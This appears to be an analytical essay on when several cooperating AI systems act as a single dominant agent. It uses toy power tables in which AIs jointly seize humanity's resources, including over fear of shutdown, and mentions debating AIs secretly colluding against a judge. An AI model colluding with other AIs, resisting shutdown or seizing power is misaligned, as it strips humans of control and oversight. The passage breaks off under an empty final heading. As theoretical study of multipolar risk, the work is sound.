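# When Many Cooperating AI Systems Amount to One: Defining a De Facto Singleton

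## What a singleton is, and how a group could be one

People who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often sort possible futures by how many powerful AI systems end up in charge. In some futures, one system outgrows all its rivals and from then on decides everything important, an outcome usually called a singleton. In others, several systems share power and trade, fight, or mostly ignore each other. Many scenarios are easy to sort this way. A harder case is a world where several AI systems with different goals hold nearly all the power and have agreed not to attack each other and to deal with everyone else together. It is not obvious whether one agent runs that world or several do.

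Counting machines doesn't settle it. One AI system can run as thousands of copies on thousands of computers, and anyone who has to deal with it may still do best to treat it as a single actor. Countries are similar. France contains millions of people who disagree with each other, and a foreign government negotiating with France can usually ignore that. (Usually, though not always: sometimes the foreign government does better by courting the opposition or waiting for an election, and then the disagreements inside the country are exactly what counts.)

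Whether a group of AIs amounts to a singleton matters because arguments that several AIs are safer than one depend largely on the assumption that the AIs do not act as one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make such an argument in *The Polarity Problem*.

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He wrote that the agency's powers included preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

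The boundary of the domain depends on which agencies can affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were close enough to interfere with it. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. These conditions concern the agency's standing relative to possible rivals, and a singleton could meet them with many different internal structures.

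Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton are single minds or close to it: a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A dictatorship is nearly as simple. His other examples bear on how a group could be a singleton.

Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, even though its citizens want different things and constantly work against each other. A singleton "need not be monolithic", and its inhabitants or their representatives can decide what it does. The single agency is easy to identify in this case because there is a government, though that government need not do much. LessWrong's *Singleton* (2020), an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, notes that a singleton could leave diverse forms of organization alone within strict limits.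 Bostrom goes further and imagines a machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, so unobtrusively that the inhabitants hardly notice it in daily life.

A second example involves no government. If every sufficiently advanced culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everybody who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense, and so as a singleton.

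Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. While few agents follow it, a hold-out loses little. Once enough agents follow it and can identify and punish those who don't, a purely self-interested hold-out does better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone follows it. Agents don't have to adopt each other's goals for this to happen; they only have to find that complying serves their own interests. Bostrom adds that the code has to be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior" across world society. A code consisting only of "keep your promises and don't steal" would presumably fall short, because it would leave open what the world as a whole would do.

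This is the closest of Bostrom's cases to a group of AI systems with an agreement. The parties have separate goals and no common government, and they comply out of self-interest.

### Solving problems together, and being one agency

Why put a dictator and a moral code under the same heading? Bostrom's answer is that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem, in the sense relevant here, is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the result is worse for all of them than some result they could have reached together. Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve and that a world of many independent agencies might not:

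- Dangerous arms races, which are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonize space that burns up resources everyone could have used. The economist Robin Hanson has a model that predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
- Extreme inequality, where one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources.
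- Evolution toward a dystopia, where the agents that multiply fastest are not the ones anybody would want to fill the world. A singleton could change which traits lead to reproductive success.

This criterion concerns what an arrangement can do, regardless of how many minds it contains, so a group of AIs can qualify. If their agreement reliably stops them from racing for weapons and for space, then in those two respects they have done what a single ruler would have done, without merging.

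A group's cruelty to outsiders is no evidence that it isn't a singleton, even though inequality is on the list. Bostrom requires the ability to prevent such inequality, which a group can have without using it, and he says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. Three AIs that cooperate perfectly with each other could therefore be a singleton even if they used their joint lead to strip humanity of everything it has. Bostrom notes that a party that grabbed power in this way might become a singleton by doing so.

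The phrase "a single decision-making agency" is harder for a group to satisfy. Two countries that sign and keep an arms-control treaty have solved a coordination problem, and if they were the only two countries with weapons, it would be a global one. But nobody would call them one agency, because they have agreed only about missiles, can still disagree about everything else, and can each withdraw. The power to prevent internal threats is another obstacle. A world republic can use its police and army against a rebellious province, but an alliance has no such power if its strongest members could leave and fight the rest, even if they all get along now. Bostrom mentions the two powers after his definition, as things a singleton would have. The LessWrong entry includes them in the definition, so an alliance that cannot guard against its own members does not meet it.

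So some groups meet one half of the concept but not the other. The closest Bostrom comes to a threshold is his condition that the moral code produce coordinated and goal-directed behavior, but he gives no method for telling when a group meets it. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says humanity is a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". This helps because one can check a group's conduct without first deciding what an agency is, but "roughly" leaves open how closely that conduct must resemble a coherent agent's.

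Bostrom's worries about singletons suggest checking whether a group of cooperating AIs keeps the pressures that correct bad policies. He observes that in a world of independent states, a state with a ruinous economic system tends to suffer for it. Competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, other states may intervene, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of this happens in a bad singleton. AIs could agree to defend each other against outside attack and still keep these pressures, with each member free to outcompete a badly run one. But if they also agreed never to compete, and never to let ideas or subjects cross the borders between them, they would remove these pressures as thoroughly as a single ruler could.

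### Where the line is blurry

The same difficulty came up in the discussion under *Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016), an essay that set out a framework for comparing predictions about what happens when AI systems rapidly become more capable than people. The framework's two end states were a singleton, in which one superintelligent agent controls everything, and a stable multipolar outcome, in which multiple agents each control some resources.

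Hoffman had already made one exception to counting agents separately, by assuming that agents with the same utility function will coordinate well enough to count as a single agent. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make that number as high as it can on average.) In the comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt favored a wider exception, defining "singleton" to include "cooperative singletons", in which the world acts in a consistently unified way because actors who started out with distinct goals cooperate enough. Hoffman conceded that the line between fairly cooperative multipolar worlds and singletons was "a bit blurry", and he called this a major weakness of his attempt to divide the possibilities cleanly.

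His reply included cases on both sides of the blurry line between a singleton and a multipolar world. In one, most of the AIs agree to share power and jointly design an oversight system that can take over any of them at will but does nothing except enforce the agreement. In another, the AIs don't fight because there is so much unclaimed space that each does better by expanding into it. They arrange trade case by case when they meet, and they never build a common enforcer because that would take more resources up front than the occasional conflict does. Hoffman regards this second world as essentially multipolar.

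Both worlds are mostly peaceful, so an observer who saw only that the AIs weren't fighting could not tell them apart. In the first, the AIs have made something that decides for all of them, at least about the matters the agreement covers. In the second, the AIs have decided nothing jointly, and the peace would end as soon as the unclaimed space ran out or one of them found a way to attack without losing much.

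Some writers describe this division with the words "unipolar" and "multipolar", which come from international relations, but the words don't resolve it. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), a world is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two centers of power, though people also use "multipolar" loosely for anything with more than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the pair to superintelligences: a single superintelligence shapes a unipolar future, and several shape a multipolar one "through their cooperative or adversarial interactions". On this usage, a future shaped by a group of AIs would be multipolar even if they cooperated on everything forever. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* (2024) defines the term as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which leaves open whether a group can be an agent.

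It seems best to use "multipolar" to mean only that there is more than one powerful agent with its own goals, and to ask separately whether those agents act as one. If together they act as a single agent with all their resources would, at least for the question at hand, they are a de facto singleton. If they act together on some matters but keep separate goals and the power to act alone on others, they are a coalition.

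### Agreements, and a small world to try them on

In game theory, a Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Avoiding a destructive war is often a Pareto improvement for the AIs that would have fought it, which gives them a reason to make an agreement. Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on which parties are counted. If only the AIs are counted, dividing up humanity's property could be a Pareto improvement.

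A binding agreement can't be broken once the parties have made it. A self-enforcing agreement can be broken, but each party, and each subgroup strong enough to break it, prefers to keep it. Bostrom's moral code is meant to be self-enforcing. Hoffman's oversight system, once it is running, makes an agreement binding. Hoffman also mentions reputation and self-modification as ways to enforce a deal between AIs. Reputation helps make a deal self-enforcing, because the prospect of a bad reputation discourages betrayal. Self-modification, if it works, makes a deal binding, because an AI rewrites itself so that it can no longer want to betray its partners.

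The small world contains three AI systems, A, B and C, and humanity. A has 40 units of power, B has 35, C has 15 and humanity has 10. "Power" includes weapons, computing hardware, money and everything else that helps in a fight. In a conflict, the side with more power wins, and equal power gives a stalemate. This is much cruder than any real conflict, but it makes the consequences of each kind of agreement easy to work out. If all four take part, they can split into two sides in seven ways.

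| One side | Other side | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, humanity | 40 to 60 | A loses |
| B | A, C, humanity | 35 to 65 | B loses |
| C | A, B, humanity | 15 to 85 | C loses |
| Humanity | A, B, C | 10 to 90 | Humanity loses |
| A, B | C, humanity | 75 to 25 | A and B win |
| A, C | B, humanity | 55 to 45 | A and C win |
| B, C | A, humanity | 50 to 50 | Stalemate |

None of the three AIs is a singleton by itself. Even A, the strongest, loses if the rest combine against it. A single AI with 90 units would face no threat, since the only other power would be humanity with its 10.

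Suppose A, B and C make their agreement. Together they hold the same 90 units as the single AI, so they are exactly as strong against humanity. But B and C could turn on A, and they would win by 50 to 40 if humanity stayed out of it. If humanity sided with A, the fight would be a stalemate, so humanity could decide whether A survives, even though it would lose to any of the AIs one on one. If the agreement is binding, neither fight happens, and the group is as safe from its own members as a single AI would be. If it isn't binding, the group can prevent internal threats only for as long as B and C prefer cooperating with A to attacking it.

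The other power in Bostrom's definition, control over the major features of the domain, depends on what the AIs have agreed on. A, B and C might have agreed only on how to deal with humanity. They would then back that one policy with their combined 90 units but keep competing over everything else.

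## What it means for a group to be strategically equivalent to one agent

Whether several AIs can be treated as one depends on the purpose. Suppose A, B and C have agreed only on how to deal with humanity. A general who is planning humanity's defense and expects only an attack can treat them as one AI with 90 units without making the plan worse. An arms dealer can't treat them as one, because B still worries about A and so buys weapons that a single AI would have no use for.

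A group is strategically equivalent to one agent if replacing it with a single agent that has the group's pooled resources would change no outcome within a stated range of situations. A claim that several AIs are equivalent to one is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom, in which situations, and for how long.

The observer matters because people care about different outcomes. The general wants to know whether humanity keeps its 10 units, while the dealer wants to know what B will buy. The range of situations matters because a group that cooperates under attack might stop cooperating when one member is offered a bribe or gets a new weapon that the others lack. The period matters because the reasons for acting together can disappear. Three AIs that cooperate only until humanity is no longer an obstacle are equivalent to one AI until then, and that may be the only period humanity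 cares about.

Anyone making the comparison must also choose a goal for the imaginary single agent before seeing what the group does. Otherwise, they could pick a goal that makes almost any uncoordinated behavior look like that agent's plan.

### Three tests

No single author proposes the three tests below as a set. They draw on Bostrom's remark that a singleton can prevent internal threats to its supremacy, his list of coordination problems, and more recent work on when a group has a goal of its own.

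- The outsider test: can an outsider change the outcome by an offer or threat to some members that would fail against a single agent? If so, the group fails.
- The conflict-cost test: does the group avoid the losses from rivalry, such as arms races, that a single agent would avoid?
- The single-aim test: does one stable objective predict what the group does as circumstances change?

To illustrate the conflict-cost test, suppose three AIs have 90 units of power in total, and each uses a tenth of its share to guard against the other two. That leaves 81 units to use against anyone else. Humanity has only 10, so it would lose to either the group or a single AI with 90. But an outsider with 85 units would lose to the single AI and beat the group. Whether the 9 lost units matter therefore depends on the opponent.

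The single-aim test concerns how the group behaves when circumstances change. Suppose each AI runs its own part of the world, and then 10 units of A's factories burn down while B's grow by 10. The group still has 90 units in total. A single AI that lost some factories in one place and gained as many in another would keep pursuing the same objective. But unless the agreement compensates A, the group will now make less of what A likes and more of what B likes, so a prediction based on one fixed objective will be wrong.

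A group can pass one test and fail another. For example, the two countries with the arms-control treaty avoid a missile race but do not share a single aim.

### Humanity's offer to A

To illustrate the outsider test, suppose the AIs can seize humanity's 10 units without losing any of their own and will share them in proportion to power. A would get 40/90 of the 10 units, or about 4.44, B about 3.89 and C about 1.67. Humanity then offers A 5 units to change sides. If A accepts, A and humanity have 50 units between them, since the transfer doesn't change their total. B and C also have 50, so the conflict is a stalemate. Humanity loses 5 units instead of 10, and A gains 5 instead of 4.44.

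One AI with 90 units would refuse the same offer, because it can take all 10. The total power facing humanity is the same in both cases but the outcomes differ, so a group whose members are free to accept fails the test. Any other offer between 4.44 and 10 would give the same result, because it is more than A's share of the loot and less than the single AI can take.

Humanity could also approach the others. For each choice, the table gives the share of the loot the deserters would give up, which is the least they would want in return.

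| Who changes sides | Least they would want | Humanity's side against the rest | Result for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.44 | 50 to 50 | Stalemate |
| B | 3.89 | 45 to 55 | Loses |
| C | 1.67 | 25 to 75 | Loses |
| B and C | 5.56 | 60 to 40 | Wins |
| A and C | 6.11 | 65 to 35 | Wins |
| A and B | 8.33 | 85 to 15 | Wins |

If C changed sides for as little as 2 units, humanity would still lose, and so would C. The switch would show that C is disloyal, but the group would not fail the test for that reason, because the outcome for humanity would be the same as against a single AI.

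Threats, like offers, can get A to change sides. Suppose humanity can destroy 5 units of whatever it targets, and threatens to do this to A unless A changes sides. Joining the seizure would now leave A worse off by 0.56 units, so A does better by giving in. The single AI would ignore the threat, because it would gain 10 units and lose 5.

A might take the deal, and not only for the extra half unit. After a successful seizure, A would have 44.44 units and B and C together would have 55.56, and humanity could no longer help A against them. If A takes the deal, it has 45 units and humanity has 5, which is just enough to hold B and C to a stalemate. So if A distrusts its partners, it has some reason to keep humanity around. But A has to trust humanity to stay on its side afterwards, and it can't accept the deal at all if it has bound itself to the agreement with B and C.

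The example also assumes that the seizure destroys nothing. If the fighting destroyed 6 of humanity's 10 units, a single AI would get only 4 by force and would accept an offer of 5 instead, so that offer couldn't show whether humanity faced one AI or three. An offer of 3 could, because a single AI would refuse it, while A would accept it over a 1.78 share of the remaining 4. A group therefore fails the test if any one offer splits it, and passes only if it withstands every offer and threat in the stated range.

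### Goals that belong to a group

AI safety researchers discuss the question behind the single-aim test as emergent agency. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a group's emergent capabilities from its emergent goals, and illustrate both with termites. A colony can build a mound that no single termite could. It would also be odd to describe one termite as trying to build a mound, but assuming that the colony is trying to build one predicts its behavior very well. Hammond and colleagues consider this reason enough to ascribe the goal to the colony, because they ascribe goals only where doing so helps with prediction.

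A group of AIs can gain new capabilities without gaining a goal. An AI that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesizes chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds. The group would be more dangerous than its parts, but without a goal of its own it would not be much like a single agent. A group could also develop a goal that nobody gave it. For example, moderation bots could together steadily push the politics of a social network in one direction, although the developers gave each bot only the job of raising engagement or filtering out disliked content. This possibility was speculative in 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

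*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) carried out an earlier suggestion to use causal games, a kind of mathematical model, to make the idea of a group's goal precise.

### When a one-agent model is valid

A causal game is a diagram whose nodes are agents' decisions, chance events and payoffs, and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with two layers, one for the events and one for the rule behind each event, which they call its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is the decision-maker's policy. A's best policy may depend on B's, and B's on A's. A solution is a set of mechanisms in which none would change given the others. A game can have several solutions. If two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football, then both going to the opera is a solution, and so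 is both going to the football. In a third solution they choose at random, each picking their own favorite two thirds of the time.

A rationality relation specifies, for a given utility function, which policies count as rational in each possible setting of all the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, where a policy counts as rational if no other policy gives higher expected utility while everything else stays fixed. A decision-maker is an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if its policy counts as rational in every setting.

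That definition is much too broad. A rock is a perfect best responder if its utility function gives every outcome the same value, because then lying still is as good as anything else. Describing the rock this way isn't wrong, but it yields no useful predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that changes its behavior, given the same observations, between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock. This partly addresses the worry about choosing a group's goal after the fact, because a goal that fits any behavior is not enough to make the group a non-trivial agent.

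What remains is to compare a detailed model that contains many agents with a simple model that contains fewer. The modeler first says which parts of the detailed model make up each part of the simple one. The policies of A, B and C might together make up the policy of a single AI. The modeler then needs two translations. One, written τ, turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple model. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the detailed model's mechanisms into interventions on the simple model's mechanisms. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the following holds for every intervention *y* that ω covers:

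$$P_{S(M;\,y)}(\tau(V)) = P_{S(M^*;\,\omega(y))}(V^*)$$

Here *M* is the detailed model and *V* its events, *M\** and *V\** are the simple counterparts, and *S* stands for the solutions. On the left side, the modeler changes the detailed model, lets all the agents adjust, and then translates the resulting probabilities. On the right side, the modeler translates the change first and then lets the simple model adjust. The two results have to agree, including when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

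This is close to strategic equivalence, with the interventions serving as the stated range of situations. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of interventions to the modeler, and in the small world that choice determines whether the one-agent model is valid. If the only interventions are changes in humanity's power, from 0 up to 80 units, and the three AIs keep their agreement throughout, they win every time, as a single AI with 90 units would, so the one-agent model is valid. It stops being valid if the modeler adds an intervention in which humanity offers A 5 units. The natural translation is that humanity offers the single AI 5 units. A may accept in the detailed model, but the AI refuses in the simple model, so the equation fails.

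### Two parts with neither part's goal

The main worked example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions, preferring whichever the critic rates highest. The critic only tries to predict rewards accurately, so neither part is trying to get rewards.

Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, each of which leads to state X or state Y. The first leads to X 20% of the time and the second 70% of the time. X brings a reward of 1 and Y brings none. An accurate critic predicts an expected reward of 0.2 for the first action and 0.7 for the second, so the actor picks the second. If the reward moves to Y instead, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor switches to the first action. Whatever the numbers are, the actor and critic together choose the action with the highest expected reward. Jørgensen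 and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-maximizing agent and no critic is a strong abstraction of this two-part system.

Earlier researchers had suggested drawing the actor and critic as one agent without showing why this was legitimate. A standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the system behaves as if something in it did. The proof also explains this behavior, by showing that the incentive belongs to the pair. Similarly, someone who inspected a group of AIs one at a time and found no member with a worrying goal could miss a goal that belongs to the group.

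Under best response, agents that share a goal can still fail to be equivalent to one agent. Hoffman assumed that agents with the same utility function would coordinate well enough to count as one, but Jørgensen and colleagues give a small counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1. But if the two agents have arrived at 0 and 0, switching alone would take either of them from 1 to nothing, so the pair can get stuck where a single agent never would.

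The result changes if each agent reasons that the other will adapt to its choice. Each then picks 1, and the pair behaves like a single agent. Advanced AIs could probably solve a problem this simple by talking to each other, but the counterexample still shows that wanting the same thing is not enough without some account of how the agents reach the same plan.

The same framework can sometimes rule out a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group's decision is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, each member's policy is fixed (it stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms), and the translation loses none of the information that the group's decision depends on. Under these conditions, the group can't revise its policy because its members never revise theirs.

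Without the condition about information, the simple model could make an agent's rule appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose C always fires when it sees a red signal and holds back when it sees a blue one, but the simple model records only that C saw a signal. If red signals become more common, C will appear to have become more willing to fire on a signal.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help to check AI debates, in which two AIs argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. Such debates are worthless as a safeguard if the two AIs are secretly working together. The current proposition would not help much, because it applies to AIs with fixed policies, and AIs capable enough to worry about mostly revise theirs. A fixed policy can also be elaborate, and a group of AIs can be dangerous without being a non-trivial agent together, as three AIs with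 an unchangeable rule to attack humanity on sight would be.

### A thousand voters and five countries

To see how well one-agent models work when they are only approximately right, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses a pollution level. A citizen's utility is

$$U = a q - b q^2 - d Q^2$$

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total over all five. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers some citizens' *a*, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and the countries then settle into a new equilibrium.

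The simple model has one agent per country, with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. It trained on 1,000 sampled interventions, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the intervention and predicts the pollution levels that would have occurred without it. They tried three ways for a country to make up its mind:

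| Voting method | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

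The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method has an exact one-agent model that can be worked out on paper, so the missing 5% comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. The figure for median voting is therefore more impressive than it looks, since about 95% was the best the neural network could have achieved.

The random dictator's score is harder to interpret. In any one draw, a single citizen decides for the country, so each decision is highly unified. But the citizens disagree, and nobody can use a fixed set of national preferences to predict who will win the draw. Most of the error probably comes from this luck, since the baseline's error is also nearly four times as large as under the other methods. Still, an outsider dealing with such a country over many draws would gain little from treating it as one agent with stable goals.

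The experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues is a proof of concept that uses invented citizens and favors simplicity over realism. The thousand citizens become five agents, which go on polluting at each other's expense, so the world as a whole is nothing like a singleton. When a tax changes what some citizens want, the model represents this as a change in what their country wants. This is a sensible way to predict pollution, but an outsider who can change a country's goal by paying some of its citizens has found the kind of opening that the outsider test is meant to detect. The translation ω can hide that opening by treating a bribe to one member as a change in the whole group's goal. A group may therefore count as an agent in this framework without being strategically equivalent to an agent with one stable aim.

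### Groups that have to make up their minds

Some philosophers require more of a group agent than predictable behavior. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency in their book. An agent needs states that represent how things are, like beliefs, states that motivate it, like desires, and the capacity to process these states and act on them. On this view, companies, governments and universities can meet the conditions even though none of them has a brain.

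This is hard for a group, because its beliefs can easily be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose A, B and C have agreed to seize humanity's 10 units if and only if *p* and *q* are both true, where *p* is "humanity is planning to shut us down" and *q* is "seizing its power would prevent this". They vote as follows.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
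| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each AI is consistent, but the group has accepted *p*, accepted *q*, and rejected the claim that both are true. The AIs attack humanity if they vote on the reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote on the conclusion directly. Giving the stronger AIs more votes doesn't change this, because any two of the three have at least 50 of the 90 units, so the same pairs win.

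This is the discursive dilemma, which first came up in legal scholarship about courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method for turning the members' judgments into group judgments must meet three conditions. It must work for every combination of consistent individual judgments. It must give no member special weight. And the group's judgment on each proposition must depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. No method that meets all three conditions can guarantee the group a set of judgments that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

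Groups do function, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options:

- The members can talk until their views line up. Majority voting is safe, for an odd number of members, if one can arrange them from left to right so that on every proposition the "yes" votes are all on one side. The views of the member in the middle then prevail. But a group can't count on its members' views lining up.
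- One member can decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. The group's judgments are then as coherent as that member's. If A had this role, the group would resemble a single agent mainly because A is one.
- The group can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. Members then have to agree on what counts as a premise, and they may not.
- The group can accept only what a large enough supermajority supports. With the three propositions in the example, this means more than two thirds, which for three voters with one vote each is everybody. A, B and C would then have no view on *p*, on *q*, or on whether both are true, and a group that settles so little can't do much.

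A group that votes on premises can even approve something that all its members oppose. List and Pettit describe three employees, who own their company, deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee opposes the purchase because they doubt one of the three reasons for it, but each doubts a different one. Every reason therefore wins by two votes to one, and the group approves the purchase. AIs using the same procedure could seize power from humanity even though each of them thought it a mistake, so questioning them individually might not reveal the danger.

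The dilemma can also arise gradually when a group decides one question at a time. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, each by majority vote, and in September find that it has to cut other spending whether or not most members want to. Similarly, a group of AIs could look like one agent on each occasion but make incompatible commitments over a longer period.

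### What prediction misses, and what procedures miss

A group can predictably behave like one agent for reasons that won't last. Suppose A, B and C never consult each other, and each independently finds it useful to weaken humanity. While that holds, a model that treats them as one agent may predict them perfectly. But a modeler who has tested it only in situations where their interests coincide has no grounds for expecting it to work when A and B want the same factory. Knowing that the AIs had a working procedure for settling disagreements would help the modeler judge such cases, so List and Pettit are right to care about how a group reaches its judgments.

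But a group can have an excellent procedure and still be unable to keep its members from leaving. Suppose the three AIs vote on premises, derive their conclusions without error, and keep a complete record of the group's beliefs and plans. They could meet all three conditions for agency. If humanity then offers A 5 units and nothing binds A to the group, A leaves and the group is down to 50 units against 50, however consistent its plans are. A test based on procedures can also miss groups like the followers of Bostrom's moral code, who might coordinate a whole world without holding a vote.

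Philosophers disagree about whether groups literally have beliefs and goals. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes List as a realist who holds that firms, courts and states really are goal-directed agents, because social science can't make sense of their behavior otherwise. Velasquez objects that only individuals have minds in which intentions can reside, and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Strategic equivalence doesn't depend on who is right. If three AIs act against humanity exactly as one would, whatever humanity offers or threatens, they do the same damage whether the group's intentions are real or as-if. The dispute matters more for questions of blame.

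### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when generals and card players each knew a good deal about conflict but nobody had put that knowledge into a common form. He wants a theory in which a group and its members are the same type of object. A theory that turns a set of agents into a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract can't be a member of a larger group. He also wants the theory to be rich enough for real situations and to represent goals and beliefs at every level.

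Jørgensen and colleagues meet part of this demand. In their framework, the collective is an agent by the same definition as its members, so it could in turn be combined with other agents. The framework represents goals explicitly but mostly leaves beliefs implicit, whereas Kulveit wants to allow a corporation and its employees to have different beliefs about the world and about each other.

The bigger gap concerns dealings between a group and its own members. Kulveit wants to describe conflicts between the levels, such as a corporation trying to make its employees more loyal, or a group gaining agency to its members' detriment. He says he has no satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real superagent from agents that happen to be together, and for now he judges by whether treating the group as an agent is useful. Jørgensen and colleagues also leave predicting when collective agency will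 emerge to future work.

A one-agent model of A, B and C would leave out important relations among them. Suppose B and C find a way to stop A from taking humanity's offer. The three AIs then act more like one agent than before, because A has lost a freedom it used to have. A one-agent model might fit their conduct toward humanity perfectly from then on, but it would not represent A separately, so it could not show what B and C did to A or whether A might one day undo it.

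## Coordination on some matters but not on others

The scope of an agreement is the set of matters it covers. On those matters a group of AIs can behave exactly like one agent, while its members compete as hard as ever over everything else. A, B and C could make agreements about at least six matters:

| Matter | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on each other | No member attacks another | Each has to be ready for an attack by the other two |
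| Treatment of outsiders | One policy toward humanity, with 90 units behind it | Humanity can make a separate deal with each |
| New AIs | No member builds another powerful AI unless the others consent | Each can build itself allies |
| Unclaimed resources | The members divide them in advance or leave them alone | Whoever arrives first takes them |
| Research | The members share discoveries, or ban dangerous ones | Each keeps its discoveries secret and hopes for a lead |
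| Trade | The members fix the terms | Each gets the best price it can |

Suppose the three AIs agree on only two things, not attacking one another and how to treat outsiders. Humanity then faces a single policy, and if the AIs trust the pact, none of them guards against the others. But each still builds new AIs, hides its discoveries and races the others for unclaimed minerals. The group therefore hasn't solved the race for space, one of the problems Bostrom thought a singleton could solve.

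Real agreements would have messier boundaries than those in the table. "Treatment of outsiders" might mean only that the AIs fight humanity together, in which case each could still trade with humanity on its own. Humanity could then bribe A to change sides by selling it computer chips at a tenth of the normal price.

### A pact with no limit on growth

When AI systems coordinate on only some matters, what happens on a matter they haven't agreed on can wreck their agreement on another. So we can't safely consider each matter separately and count the group as one agent wherever its members have agreed.

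Suppose A, B and C have promised not to attack each other and have agreed on nothing else. C finds a large unclaimed deposit of minerals, builds factories, and doubles its power from 15 units to 30 without breaking its promise. The table shows how three possible fights would go before and after this growth, and what would happen if C's power doubled again.

| Fight | C has 15 | C has 30 | C has 60 |
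|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 35 to 15, B wins | 35 to 30, B wins | 35 to 60, B loses |
| A and humanity against B and C | 50 to 50, stalemate | 50 to 65, A and humanity lose | 50 to 95, A and humanity lose |
| A and B against C and humanity | 75 to 25, A and B win | 75 to 40, A and B win | 75 to 70, A and B win |

A is immediately at risk. If B and C broke the pact now, A could no longer hold them to a stalemate, even with humanity's help. B can still beat C one on one, but only by 5 units, and it couldn't if C doubled again. Even A and B together would then win only narrowly, and another 5 units for C would bring them to a stalemate. So A and B both have a reason to attack C soon, while they can still win easily. C can predict this, so it has a reason to arm.

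A single AI that grew from 90 units to 105 would simply be stronger. The group has also grown to 105, but C's growth has made it harder for humanity to split with bribes and its members more likely to fight each other. Humanity used to need to bribe only A, whose share of the loot was 4.44 units. Now it needs to bribe two of the AIs, and the pair with the smallest combined share is B and C, at about 6.19 units.

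A binding pact would prevent the attack on C, but it wouldn't stop C from growing. After two more doublings C would have 120 units, against 85 for everyone else combined. The world could go from three powers to one without any party breaking the pact.

The obvious remedy is to limit growth, but the AIs have to decide what counts as growth. C could respect a cap on factories and still invent better weapons. It could also build a new AI that isn't party to the agreement and let it own the factories, or buy what it needs from A. A useful limit on growth therefore tends to cover research, new AIs and trade as well.

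An agreement doesn't have to cover everything. If A and B disagree about what music to play in their own territories, the balance of power stays the same and neither gains leverage over the other. The dangerous omissions are matters that shift power between the members or give one of them something to withhold.

### Using one matter to win another

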